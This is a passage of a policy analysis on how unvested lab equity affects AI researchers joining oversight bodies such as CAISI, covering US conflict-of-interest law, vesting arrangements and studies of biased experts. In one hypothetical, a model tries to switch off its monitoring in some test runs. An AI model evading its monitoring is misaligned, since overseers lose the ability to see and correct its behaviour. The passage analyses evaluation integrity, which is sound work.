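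A low count of former lab staff at an oversight body may partly reflect the skills the body was looking for, rather than the effect of forfeiture. METR, for example, has hired people straight from university and from other nonprofits.

### Other reasons to stay at a lab

Salary is the most obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, according to Fortune (2026), while ordinary US federal salaries stop a little below $200,000. Over two years, the gap is roughly $240,000 to $410,000, far less than the $3.15 million in equity that Omar would lose after discounts. For someone with only $300,000 of unvested shares, the salary gap could easily matter as much, and protecting the equity would then remove only about half the financial barrier.

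The computing power and influence that labs offer may matter more than either. CAISI has had trouble offering influence even within the government. NDTV notes that CAISI was not among the agencies taking part in Gold Eagle, a White House programme for sharing information about software vulnerabilities, although the programme is close to CAISI's own work on cybersecurity.

Researchers who care about safety can also make a reasonable case for staying at a lab. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company later backed an independent auditing bill in California. A researcher who can help change a lab's position on a law may see little to gain from a junior post in government. Curi also reports that OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling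 sensitive information, so employees' freedom to push for change from inside has limits.

The constant movement between labs is only weak evidence about whether forfeiture keeps researchers out of oversight work. According to The Next Web, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer and Anthropic hired the Nobel laureate John Jumper in June 2026, both from Google. Forfeiture clearly doesn't tie researchers to one employer when another will make up the loss. If many researchers switch labs and few join oversight bodies, the reason could be that oversight bodies don't replace lost equity. But moving to another lab also keeps a researcher's salary high and provides plenty of computing power, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody cared about equity.

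Forfeiture probably keeps some researchers out of oversight work, especially those partway through vesting a large grant whose value has risen. The studies of other industries make it unlikely that sums of this size have no effect. But they don't support the claim that equity is the main obstacle, and CAISI's recent history gives even researchers with no shares to lose good reasons to hesitate.

### When equity makes leaving easier

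Selling equity can also help researchers afford a move into oversight work. In 2025, Anthropic let current employees, and former ones with at least two years' service, sell up to $2 million of shares each, Maginative reported. Someone who sold the full amount and paid 40% in tax would have kept $1.2 million, enough to cover a $150,000 annual pay cut for eight years. Anthropic's February 2026 tender was also open to former staff, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

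The study of CEOs supports the idea that accessible wealth gives people more freedom. According to the 2015 draft, some of the executives who left may have wanted time off from managerial work, in which case a pay rise would have done little to keep them. A researcher who has already sold enough shares to buy a house can likewise give less weight to salary when considering a government job. Coxon's OpenAI equity may have made it easier for him to resign without another job, though Axios does not report whether he had sold any.

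The same grant can therefore keep a researcher at a lab for the first few years and make leaving affordable later. At $50 a share, Omar would forfeit $7 million of his $8 million grant if he left after six months, but only $1 million if he left after 42 months. With faster vesting, leaving would become affordable sooner. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of the most sought-after researchers, so some of the best-paid people in the field may have relatively little to forfeit.

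Early lab employees can most easily afford to join an oversight body, because they have the most wealth and often the least equity left to vest. Unless they have sold their shares, they also hold the largest stakes in their old labs.

Donations from lab equity could pay for better salaries at nonprofit evaluators, including for staff who never owned any equity. Transformer reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that other employees also plan large donations. Evaluators that took this money would depend on donors whose fortunes came from a lab they may have to test.

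### Measuring the effect

The labs have the best data, because their records show how much unvested equity each researcher had in any month, when people resigned and often where they went. A study could compare similar colleagues whose grants happened to vest at different times, as Gong and colleagues did, and count moves to oversight bodies separately from moves to rivals. It would need to run for several years to distinguish people who never left from people who only delayed leaving. The labs have little reason to publish the data, but they could give it to outside researchers with names removed.

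OpenAI's decision to end its vesting cliff in December 2025 allows a rougher test. According to Coxon, Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026. If cliffs deter people from oversight work, moves to oversight bodies within the first six months of employment should have become more common at OpenAI than at Anthropic. But few people make such a move that early, so two or three departures either way could make the result misleading.

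Oversight bodies could collect evidence themselves by recording, for each serious candidate from a lab, the equity at stake, the salary offered and whether the person accepted. If an institute then replaced lost equity for some candidates, chosen at random, it could compare their acceptance rate with that of the other candidates. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 20% to 40% with reasonable confidence would take about 80 candidates in each group. CAISI is unlikely to make 160 offers to lab researchers any time soon, so several bodies would have to pool their records.

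None of this would reach people who never apply. To include them, a survey could ask lab researchers to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, job security, access to unreleased models and what happens to their equity. Their choices would show how much extra salary would make up for each million dollars forfeited, and whether job security matters more than either. People may give up hypothetical money more readily than real money, so the survey should include follow-ups over a few years to check who actually moved.

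## Keeping or replacing unvested grants during public service

A lab can spare a departing researcher the loss of unvested equity by letting the grant keep vesting during unpaid leave or by handing over the shares early. If it does neither, the new employer or a donor can try to make up the loss in cash. In the executive branch of the US government, which includes CAISI, all of these arrangements raise issues under a criminal law on outside pay.

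### The ban on outside pay for government work

Section 209 of title 18 of the US Code forbids executive-branch employees to take salary, or any supplement to it, from anyone but the government for their government work. If a lab paid a CAISI tester for that work, both could face a fine, and the tester could go to prison. The purpose is to prevent officials from having divided loyalties.

Officials can still have other income. A CAISI scientist may collect royalties on an old invention, because the licensee is paying for the invention, not the scientist's work at CAISI. Government lawyers therefore look for an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government job.

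Whether § 209 applies also depends on when the payment is made. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that § 209 did not cover lump sums Boeing paid to five departing employees before they started jobs in the Defense Department, because they were not yet government employees.

The ban also exempts unpaid government workers and "special government employees", who are mostly part-time advisers serving up to 130 days a year. A lab researcher who advised CAISI for a few weeks could therefore stay on the lab's payroll and keep vesting. Section 208, the separate law on conflicts of interest, would still restrict what the researcher could work on.

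### Unpaid leave and the Tech Force opinion

People on unpaid leave haven't resigned, so a grant that depends only on continued employment can keep vesting while they work elsewhere. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, needed to know whether § 209 allowed this. It was setting up the US Tech Force, a programme to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for one or two years, some of them on leave from private companies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave a qualified yes on 3 March in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026).

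The office couldn't investigate every company's leave policy, so it worked from a hypothetical case that OPM supplied. Company A is a large, diversified, publicly traded company with contracts at several federal agencies. In December 2024, it grants an employee RSUs that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, on the sole condition that he stays employed by the company. No one has discussed government service with him at that point. In January 2026, he takes unpaid leave and joins one of those agencies for 12 months. He works on specific technology projects at grade GS-14, a fairly senior level of the civil service. He makes no policy and stays out of every matter that affects Company A. A third of his grant vests during the year.

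To decide whether a payment is compensation for government service, the office uses six factors from its earlier opinions:

1. whether the agency and the company have substantial dealings with each other
2. whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf
3. whether the company has said that it means to pay for government service
4. whether the circumstances suggest that it had some other motive
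5. whether it gives the same benefit to people who don't work for the government
6. whether it hands out the benefit on a basis unrelated to government service

Company A's dealings with the agency could be a problem if the agency were small and the contract large, or if the company depended on the contract for much of its revenue. But the Office of Legal Counsel gave this little weight where the employee had no way to help the company, and recusal largely prevents the employee from helping. The third factor is easy to satisfy, because few companies would announce that they were paying someone to work for the government. OPM had also promised that its partner companies would expressly deny intending to do so.

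The fifth factor depends on what the company has done for other people. The best evidence is that it has let staff take leave for other jobs outside government. In a 2022 opinion on a Stanford academic who kept a discounted mortgage while in government, the office relied on Stanford having also extended leave for people teaching in high schools or helping start-ups. Medical and parental leave count for less because the law often requires them. Better terms for government leave would count against the company. For instance, if only staff in public service kept 13 months of health insurance, the insurance could look like pay for that service.

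The main argument for letting earlier grants vest is that Company A fixed their size, schedule and condition in December 2024, when government service was not under consideration. In 2026 it decides only whether to approve leave, and the vesting follows automatically. The office compared this with its 1976 advice on White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. That advice let an employer count the fellowship year as service when calculating a returning employee's future holiday, but not pay out several weeks of holiday as if the employee had earned them during the fellowship. The office thought RSUs were a closer question than future holiday, but still allowed them to vest.

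A new grant is riskier because the company would be choosing to give shares to someone it knew was an official. For that reason, the Office of Legal Counsel has repeatedly declined to approve discretionary stock options and separation payments from former employers. It was also wary of discretionary awards made shortly before or after a company nominates someone for the Tech Force, and advised companies to finish any such awards before choosing nominees. An older letter allows stock given purely for past work, with no regard to the person's present or future position, but a lab would find it hard to prove that a grant to a serving official met that condition.

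Researchers on leave would therefore probably have to go without refreshers. If Omar had missed one grant of 48,000 units while in government, he would have kept his $5 million by taking leave but missed out on $2.4 million in new equity.

### Where the opinion stops

The Office of Legal Counsel approved the general design but not any particular person's arrangement, and it limited its opinion to companies that resemble Company A. It excluded the elaborate pay packages of top executives. It also excluded RSUs at start-ups, because start-ups may use them to save cash rather than to keep staff, and tend to have less settled leave policies.

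Google DeepMind's staff fit the assumptions best, since Alphabet is large, listed and diversified. Anthropic is listed but depends heavily on selling AI models. OpenAI is still private, though it is hardly a typical start-up. Company A's RSUs vested based on employment alone, so an OpenAI researcher whose units also required a listing to vest would need separate advice.

The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, and a later Justice Department could withdraw it. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge someone who had relied on it in good faith. But if the department withdrew the opinion, a researcher in the middle of a two-year leave might have to choose between the job and the remaining shares.

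### The argument over the Tech Force

OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that almost anyone the government wanted from the private sector would have substantial deferred pay, that making them forfeit it would be unworkable, and that restructuring it would be complex. In his view, pay earned in previous years doesn't become pay for government service just because it vests later. He also pointed out that the opinion applies outside the technology industry, and promised more exchange programmes.

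Kupor's argument is sound for the part of an RSU that rewards past work. But labs also use RSUs to pay people to stay. If Omar resigned, his lab would owe him nothing for his unvested units, so he can't have fully earned them yet. Any units he received during leave would partly be payment for remaining attached to the lab. That still isn't payment for government work, so the conclusion on § 209 can hold, but the critics are worried about the attachment.

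In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said that the danger lay in § 208. The Justice Department had assumed that participants would recuse themselves. Painter doubted that recusal would be easy for people whose jobs nobody had yet described, and said that in the Bush years he would not have let someone with AI stock advise the government on AI.

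Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), objected to the whole plan. She asked why the government, after pushing out thousands of its own technologists, was replacing them with people who might still be beholden to a company. If the government thought these people were better suited, she said, they should leave their companies first. Leaving would cut their tie to the company, but they would again forfeit their unvested grants. Her disagreement with Kupor is therefore partly about how many good candidates would come anyway, and the studies of executives and ordinary employees can't settle that question.

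Painter's worry applies less to much of the Tech Force's work. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis by a legal research institute, found that the programme seemed to focus more on modernising old government systems than on evaluating frontier models. An engineer rebuilding a benefits website can usually avoid decisions about a former employer, and if one comes up, a colleague can take it. But LawAI argued that evaluation would fit within the programme's broad aims, and the government could still use the programme to staff CAISI.

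In August 2026 the programme's own leadership faced ethics questions. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's shares in Robinhood, a trading platform and Tech Force partner. Kupor had promoted the partnership in a December 2025 interview, and filings from June 2026 show that he then sold Robinhood stock worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. CREW asked whether he had broken § 208 or impartiality rules. An OPM spokesperson had said that his ethics review did not require him to sell, because OPM had no financial relationship with Robinhood.

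The complaint is a request for an investigation. It doesn't establish that Kupor broke any rule, and it isn't about § 209. But it matters here because relying on the Tech Force opinion is safe only if agencies keep participants out of their companies' affairs. OPM runs the programme, and if Kupor, its director, took part in a matter that affected his shares, outsiders would have less reason to trust assurances about the participants.

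Legal clearance hasn't been enough to fill the programme. About 500 engineers had started by mid-November, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Federal officials blamed slow onboarding and hiring rules that favour veterans. The shortfall is weak evidence about whether equity deters people, because most recruits are early in their careers. OPM expected the opinion to matter mainly for the hundred or more managers it wanted from partner companies, Nextgov/FCW reported. OpenAI and xAI are among the partners. Neither Nextgov/FCW nor LawAI names Anthropic as a partner, but both lists are incomplete.

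### Accelerated vesting

A lab could instead let the researcher's whole grant vest on departure. The researcher would then resign outright, ending the employment tie that concerns Brown. Under the reasoning in *Crandon*, § 209 should not apply if the researcher receives the shares before the government job begins.

If they arrive later, the lab's motive matters. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel approved an agreement to accelerate a federal employee's stock. The company had made similar agreements with former employees who needed to comply with accounting rules or divide property in a divorce. The office saw this as a sign that the company was helping people meet their legal obligations, not rewarding them for joining the government. The company did not have to show that it had done the same for someone moving to a competitor.

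The Office of Legal Counsel has also tolerated some departures from standard terms. *Severance Agreement Between a Prospective Federal Appointee and His Law Firm* found no breach of § 209 even though the severance terms differed in some respects from the firm's partnership agreement.

But an arrangement that is lawful under § 209 can still keep the researcher from working on matters involving the lab. *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (2021), section 2635.503 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars an official who received such a payment before entering government from participating in any matter in which the former employer is a party. The bar lasts two years from the date of the payment, and the agency can waive it.

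A payment is "extraordinary" if it is worth more than $10,000, it falls outside the employer's established pay programme, and the employer decided on it after learning that the person was being considered for, or had accepted, a government job. The payment can be in shares or cash. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) gives the example of a company vice president whom the US president has nominated as an ambassador. The regular severance pay in the company's bylaws is not extraordinary, but an extra $50,000 from the board is, because the company had not made similar payments to other departing officers.

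The bar covers only matters that have parties. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), an official received an extraordinary payment from a coal mine operator before joining the Interior Department. For two years she can't help decide whether that company must restore a particular mining site, but she can help draft legislation covering all coal mines. By the same logic, a CAISI recruit could work on a general evaluation guide but not on a test of the old lab's latest model. OGE's *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024) came out after these editions, so a researcher should check the current wording before signing anything.

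Acceleration also requires good timing. If a lab paid three months before the job began, 21 months of the bar would remain on the first day, which is nearly the full length of a two-year post.

Political appointees have sometimes faced a stricter rule. President Biden's ethics pledge barred them from accepting a "golden parachute", which the US Office of Government Ethics defined as salary or cash that a former employer gives only to people entering government. President Trump revoked the pledge in January 2025. A later president could reinstate a similar rule, which would most affect labs whose policies cover only people entering government.

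### Bank contracts for staff entering government

Wall Street banks put early vesting into their standard contracts years ago. JPMorgan Chase had a clause that released stock awards immediately if an employee took a government job that required selling them. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, turned down the job of Treasury secretary, though he could have collected $67.8 million by taking it in 2017, according to *Saying ‘No’ to Trump Job Cost JP Morgan’s Jamie Dimon* (Wieczner, 2017).

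The New Republic's *Wall Street Pays Bankers to Work in Government* describes several other versions. Goldman Sachs offered a cash lump sum. Citigroup let executives' options continue to vest after a "Voluntary Resignation to Pursue Alternative Career", which included government work. Jack Lew, later Treasury secretary, left Citigroup with restricted stock worth $250,000 to $500,000, part of a $1.1 million package. Michael Froman, later US trade representative, received over $4 million from the bank in several payments. At Lazard, Antonio Weiss stood to get $21 million in unvested income and deferred pay. He withdrew from consideration for a senior Treasury post under pressure from financial reformers and became an adviser there instead, a job that did not require Senate confirmation.

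The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, asked seven banks to justify these terms. In letters quoted in American Banker's *AFL-CIO Questions Bank Golden Parachutes for Govt Service*, its president, Richard Trumka, asked why a bank would pay executives to leave for government when it loses valuable employees that way. He added pointedly that the banks surely did not expect favours in return. The federation called the released stock a windfall, since staff who resigned for other reasons would normally lose it.

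The banks denied that. JPMorgan's board said the bank's people had already earned the pay and that the bank should not hinder them from entering public service. Citigroup argued that its officers would get the same treatment however they left, as long as they didn't join a competitor. Wieczner reports that Dimon would have kept his stock after most kinds of departure and that the clause would only have brought the payment forward. When Gary Cohn left Goldman for the White House in 2017, all of his awards had already vested.

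So part of the dispute is factual, and checking each executive's contract can settle it. If the executive would have kept the stock after moving to a university, the bank has only changed the payment date. If the executive would have lost it, the bank has given a benefit for entering government, whatever it calls the payment. An unvested grant at a lab normally falls into the second group.

Shareholders mostly sided with the banks. Oran reports in *Union Pushes Morgan Stanley to Bar Payouts For U.S. Gov't-Job Takers* that a proposal to end the practice at Morgan Stanley won 16% of the vote. But investors were judging whether the terms were good for the bank, not whether they were good for its regulators.

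A standing clause has a clear legal advantage for a lab because the company commits to the payment before anyone has a particular job in mind. The payment is then part of an established programme and should not count as extraordinary. Citigroup's broad wording looks better than a clause limited to government, since it also covers moves to a charity or a school. A lab could extend its clause to independent evaluators. Even so, a clause doesn't resolve the critics' main complaint, that an industry would be helping to choose and enrich the people who oversee it. That concern is greater when the industry consists of a few labs and the overseer is one small centre.

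### Payments from someone else

The government can pay a recruitment bonus without violating § 209, because the money doesn't come from outside the government. Agencies can normally offer up to 25% of annual basic salary for each year the recruit agrees to serve, for up to four years. OPM can approve up to 50% a year, but the total can't exceed one year's salary. Someone who earns $180,000 and agrees to serve two years could get up to $90,000, or $180,000 with OPM's approval. Those amounts would replace 6% or 12% of the $1.49 million in unvested shares that Lena would lose.

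Donors have more money, but § 209 applies to them as much as to labs. A foundation that paid researchers a monthly supplement for working at CAISI would be doing almost exactly what the statute forbids. The Office of Legal Counsel's six factors suggest how a fund might be set up more safely. In 1982 the office considered a fund for people injured in assassination attempts. The organisers had first planned to help only federal employees, and the office counted their decision to broaden the fund in its favour. A fund for AI researchers could similarly compensate anyone who gave up lab equity for public-interest work, including at universities, nonprofits and state agencies. It would also need fixed rules for who gets how much, because the office distrusts discretionary payments by payers who know that the recipient is an official.

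A foundation could also make a single payment before the government job starts. *Crandon* concerned a former employer, but its reasoning should extend to a foundation, and the two-year bar on extraordinary payments covers only money from former employers. The payment would have to be unconditional, because if the foundation held back instalments until the researcher had served for a year, it would be paying an official for government service. The foundation could therefore pay $1.49 million to a researcher who then loses the job within days, as Collin Burns did. It should get the agency's written advice before paying. It should also consider where its money came from, because a donor with a fortune in Anthropic shares would give the researcher a new tie to a lab.

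The Intergovernmental Personnel Act can spare recruits a low federal salary, but it doesn't keep them from forfeiting unvested equity. It lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits, usually for up to two years with a possible extension of two more. The home institution can keep paying them, and the agency can reimburse it. Because the Act provides for this, their ordinary salary doesn't violate § 209, though an extra payment for taking the assignment might.

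Companies can't lend staff under the Act. A lab researcher would have to resign, forfeit her unvested equity, join an eligible institution and normally work there for at least 90 days before the assignment. If a university then paid her $350,000 a year, $150,000 more than a top federal salary, she would recover $300,000 of what she gave up over two years. That is about a fifth of Lena's loss, and more than she could get from a recruitment bonus.

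### A lab researcher at CAISI

Suppose CAISI offers Lena a two-year post after she has spent 30 months at her lab, which is now publicly listed and trades at $83 a share. The table shows what would happen to her 18,000 unvested units under each arrangement. In every case she also starts with 30,000 vested shares, which create a separate conflict of interest until she sells them.

| Arrangement | What Lena gets | Her position towards her old lab |
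|---|---|---|
| Unpaid leave for two years | $1.49 million in shares, vesting over 18 months | Still its employee, and out of its affairs throughout |
| Early vesting that the lab agrees to for her alone | $1.49 million in shares at once | Out of matters to which it is a party for two years, unless CAISI waives the bar |
| Early vesting under a standing clause | $1.49 million in shares at once | No automatic two-year bar, but more shares to sell |
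| Federal recruitment bonus | $90,000 to $180,000 in cash | No new tie |
| University post, then assignment | About $300,000 in extra salary | No new tie |

Leave looks attractive to Lena. It costs CAISI nothing beyond her salary, and she can go back to the lab if the job doesn't last. Being able to return matters at CAISI. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had abruptly ousted both Collin Burns and Chris Fall as CAISI's leaders.

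The Tech Force opinion depends on the assumption that Lena will stay out of anything that affects her lab. This would remove only a small part of the job for an engineer modernising Treasury software, but a frontier-model tester would lose the work she knows best and perhaps much of the rest. Lena's lab has only a handful of serious competitors, so a damaging report on one of them could send customers to her lab. A common testing standard could also raise her lab's costs. If CAISI applied the assumption strictly, Lena would have little left to test.

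Her case also looks weaker than Company A's on the first two factors. CAISI is a "tiny" division, according to ABC News, and it repeatedly deals with the same few labs. Those dealings may involve no money, but access to unreleased models is valuable to CAISI, and a good test result is valuable to a lab. Even in a low-grade job where she doesn't make policy, Lena could affect the result by choosing the tasks or deciding how hard to push a model.

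The Office of Legal Counsel anticipated a situation like this in a footnote, suggesting that a company with an unusually strong relationship with one agency might do well not to grant employees leave to work there. It did not think the law required the company to refuse leave, as long as the other factors were sound and the agency had proper recusal rules. For a frontier lab, CAISI is an obvious candidate for such caution.

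Selling every share would not fix the problem while Lena was on leave, because more would vest the next month and the lab would still be her employer. She would also expect to return to managers who decide her next grant. Even without pressure from them, that could affect how she felt about publishing a damaging result, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

Leave would suit other jobs at CAISI better. A researcher from a cybersecurity company could help secure the systems CAISI runs its tests on, and a lab engineer could build internal software that doesn't affect any one model's results. Leave would also suit lab staff who join agencies that use AI but don't judge it, provided they stay out of decisions about which company's models to buy.

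## Whether shareholdings change how overseers judge

Lena's shares give her a reason to go easy on her old lab, but people don't always act on their financial interests. Making evaluators sell their shares or step aside has drawbacks, so it matters how much the shares change their judgement. Nobody appears to have measured this among people who evaluate AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still lists conflicts among evaluators as a subject for further research. The nearest evidence, from drug regulation, auditing and laboratory experiments, suggests that conflicts of interest can bias experts. But the results vary widely, and some of the bias seems to come from attachments that selling the shares wouldn't remove.

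### How shares could bend an evaluation

Suppose Omar joins an independent evaluator and keeps his 60,000 vested shares in his old lab. The lab has since gone public and trades at $50 a share, so his stake is worth $3 million. Each 1% change in the share price raises or lowers that by $30,000 before tax.

Omar could judge the lab more leniently. If one of its models tries to switch off its monitoring in 4 of 200 test runs, he could call this a warning sign or a quirk of the test, and defend either description.

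He also has a financial interest in how other labs do. If a bad report on a competitor raised his old lab's share price by 1%, he would make $30,000. Keeping him away from his old lab's models would not remove this incentive.

An overseer who holds shares could also delay a damaging finding. If the lock-up on his shares ends in three weeks, another month of checks would give him time to sell before the finding is published. Selling based on an unpublished finding may be illegal insider trading, but the delay would look like diligence.

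Bias in the choice of tests would be the hardest to detect. Omar knows where his old lab's models are weak. If he steers the team away from testing those areas, every result the team publishes can be accurate, and readers won't know which tests it never ran.

Omar has other reasons to favour the lab. He has friends there, he may be proud of models he helped to build, and he may want to go back. In the earlier calculation, a possible return was worth $350,000 to him, more than ten times what a 1% fall would cost him. Selling his shares would not remove these reasons. Personal ties don't always favour the old employer, though. Someone who left after a quarrel may be too harsh, and someone who hopes to work for a rival may flatter the rival.

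Comparing former lab staff with outsiders would mix the effect of shares with other motives. To isolate the effect of shares, researchers would have to compare former staff who kept their shares with former staff who sold them. They could give both groups the same test records, vary which lab's name appears on them, and see whether the verdicts change.

### Votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. Some of these experts have financial ties to the drug's maker (the sponsor) or to its competitors. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The table gives her odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of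 members without ties. The percentages come from The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), which puts the chance of a favourable vote at 52% for members overall.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 63% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 84% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | No clear difference |

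Ownership interests made up a quarter of the reported conflicts. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release on the study, says that members who owned part of the sponsor but not its competitors also had greater odds of supporting the sponsor. AJMC, a health-care news outlet, later quoted Pham-Kanter as saying that support rose from 50% to 85% among members with an advisory role or an ownership stake. But the 84% in the original results was for members who served on advisory boards, so the 85% is not a safe estimate for shareholders.

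These results don't prove that the ties caused the votes. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drugs, and investors tend to buy shares in companies whose products they believe in. Likewise, a researcher who keeps lab shares may sincerely think the lab is careful, and making them sell would not change that opinion.

The finding about members with ties on both sides is relevant to researchers who have worked at several labs. Suppose Omar held $1 million in each of three labs. A report that lowered one lab's shares by 1% and raised the other two by 0.5% would not change the total value of his shares. He would have little reason to favour one lab, but he would still lose $30,000 if his findings lowered all three by 1%, for example by prompting stricter regulation.

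An earlier study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, had less worrying results. It covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004, of which 76 had votes suitable for analysis. Members with ties to the sponsor were not significantly more likely to support its drug, although only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug, the opposite of what one would expect if they wanted to hurt a rival. Excluding members with conflicts would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

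Conflicts of interest may have changed the outcome of a high-profile meeting in 2005, outside the period of the study. The committee was considering three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market.

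Later work has not settled the matter. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, conflicted members had a weak tendency to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were significantly less likely to do so. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at the hearings, where those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. But speakers may attend because they support a drug, and they have no duty to be impartial, so they are a poor model for an evaluator.

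The committees also differ from AI evaluators in two important ways. First, their members had less money at stake. At the time of the 2001–2004 study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. A 1% fall in the share price would have cost the largest permitted shareholder $1,000, one-thirtieth of what it would cost Omar. Second, the FDA sets the questions and the meeting date, and members vote on trials that someone else has run. Their votes can therefore reveal lenient verdicts, but not whether shareholdings affect delay or the choice of tests, where an AI evaluator has much more freedom.

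### Experiments on auditors and hired advisers

An experiment can avoid the problem of companies choosing friendly experts by assigning people to sides at random. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors on the company's side approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those on the investor's side. None of the auditors stood to gain from their answers, and all had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", which should have alerted them to the risk of bias.

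A second experiment tested the effect of money. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for more business from the client. Afterwards, each agent privately valued the company, with a $3 bonus for coming close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The payment scheme made no significant difference.

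In a third experiment every agent got the same fixed fee, and the gap remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who had chatted with their clients did not differ significantly from those who had never met them. Working for one side seems to have been enough to produce the gap.

If lab researchers respond in the same way, Omar could sell every share and still judge his old lab's models partly from the lab's point of view. But the experiments can't show that shares are harmless. The agents were playing for a few dollars, and there were only about nine of them in each combination of role and payment scheme, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. No one has tested the effect of a stake as large as $3 million.

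The agents also misjudged their own bias. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had proposed a theory of "moral seduction" that fits this result, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. Doctors make a similar mistake. In a survey cited by the New York Times, 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. Omar's sincere assurance that his shares don't influence him would therefore be weak evidence.

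### When advisers disclose the conflict

The evaluator could let Omar keep his shares and declare them in each report. Readers could then adjust for possible bias, but they would have to guess by how much. If Omar rates a danger at 3 out of 10 and discloses $3 million of shares, a reader would not know whether to treat the rating as a 4 or a 7.

Disclosure can also make the advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in six jars. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined it closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which describes the experiment with 147 students, gives these averages:

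| How advisers earned more | Average advice | Advice compared with their own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

The jars actually held $18.16 on average, so disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers inflated their own estimates. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators did not discount the advice enough.

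Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both reasons further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sah's direct replication, *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest* (2019), succeeded but found little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimates of people receiving the advice.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three: one in which advisers could build a reputation and listeners got feedback, one in which listeners could punish bad advice, and one in which advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. In real life, they argue, most bias is unintentional and an adviser can plausibly deny it. Cain is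 defending his own earlier findings here, but the objection applies well to AI evaluation, where no correct answer is revealed afterwards and two honest teams can disagree about what a model's behaviour means.

Concern for reputation may reduce bias without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found in experiments that advisers showed little bias when clients could choose them on their record. Adding disclosure brought the bias back in a form that clients found hard to detect. An evaluator could give Omar a record to protect by having colleagues without shares repeat some of his tests. This would be more useful than a declaration alone because the colleagues could find out whether he had missed anything.

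### Reasons to think the shares matter little

One argument is that a single evaluator can hardly affect a large company's value. If Omar thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that his report will lower the price by 1%, his expected loss is $1,500, about two days' pay on a $200,000 salary. Ordinary price movements are far larger. The fall in Anthropic's shares over their first two days of trading would have cost someone holding $3 million of them about $620,000.

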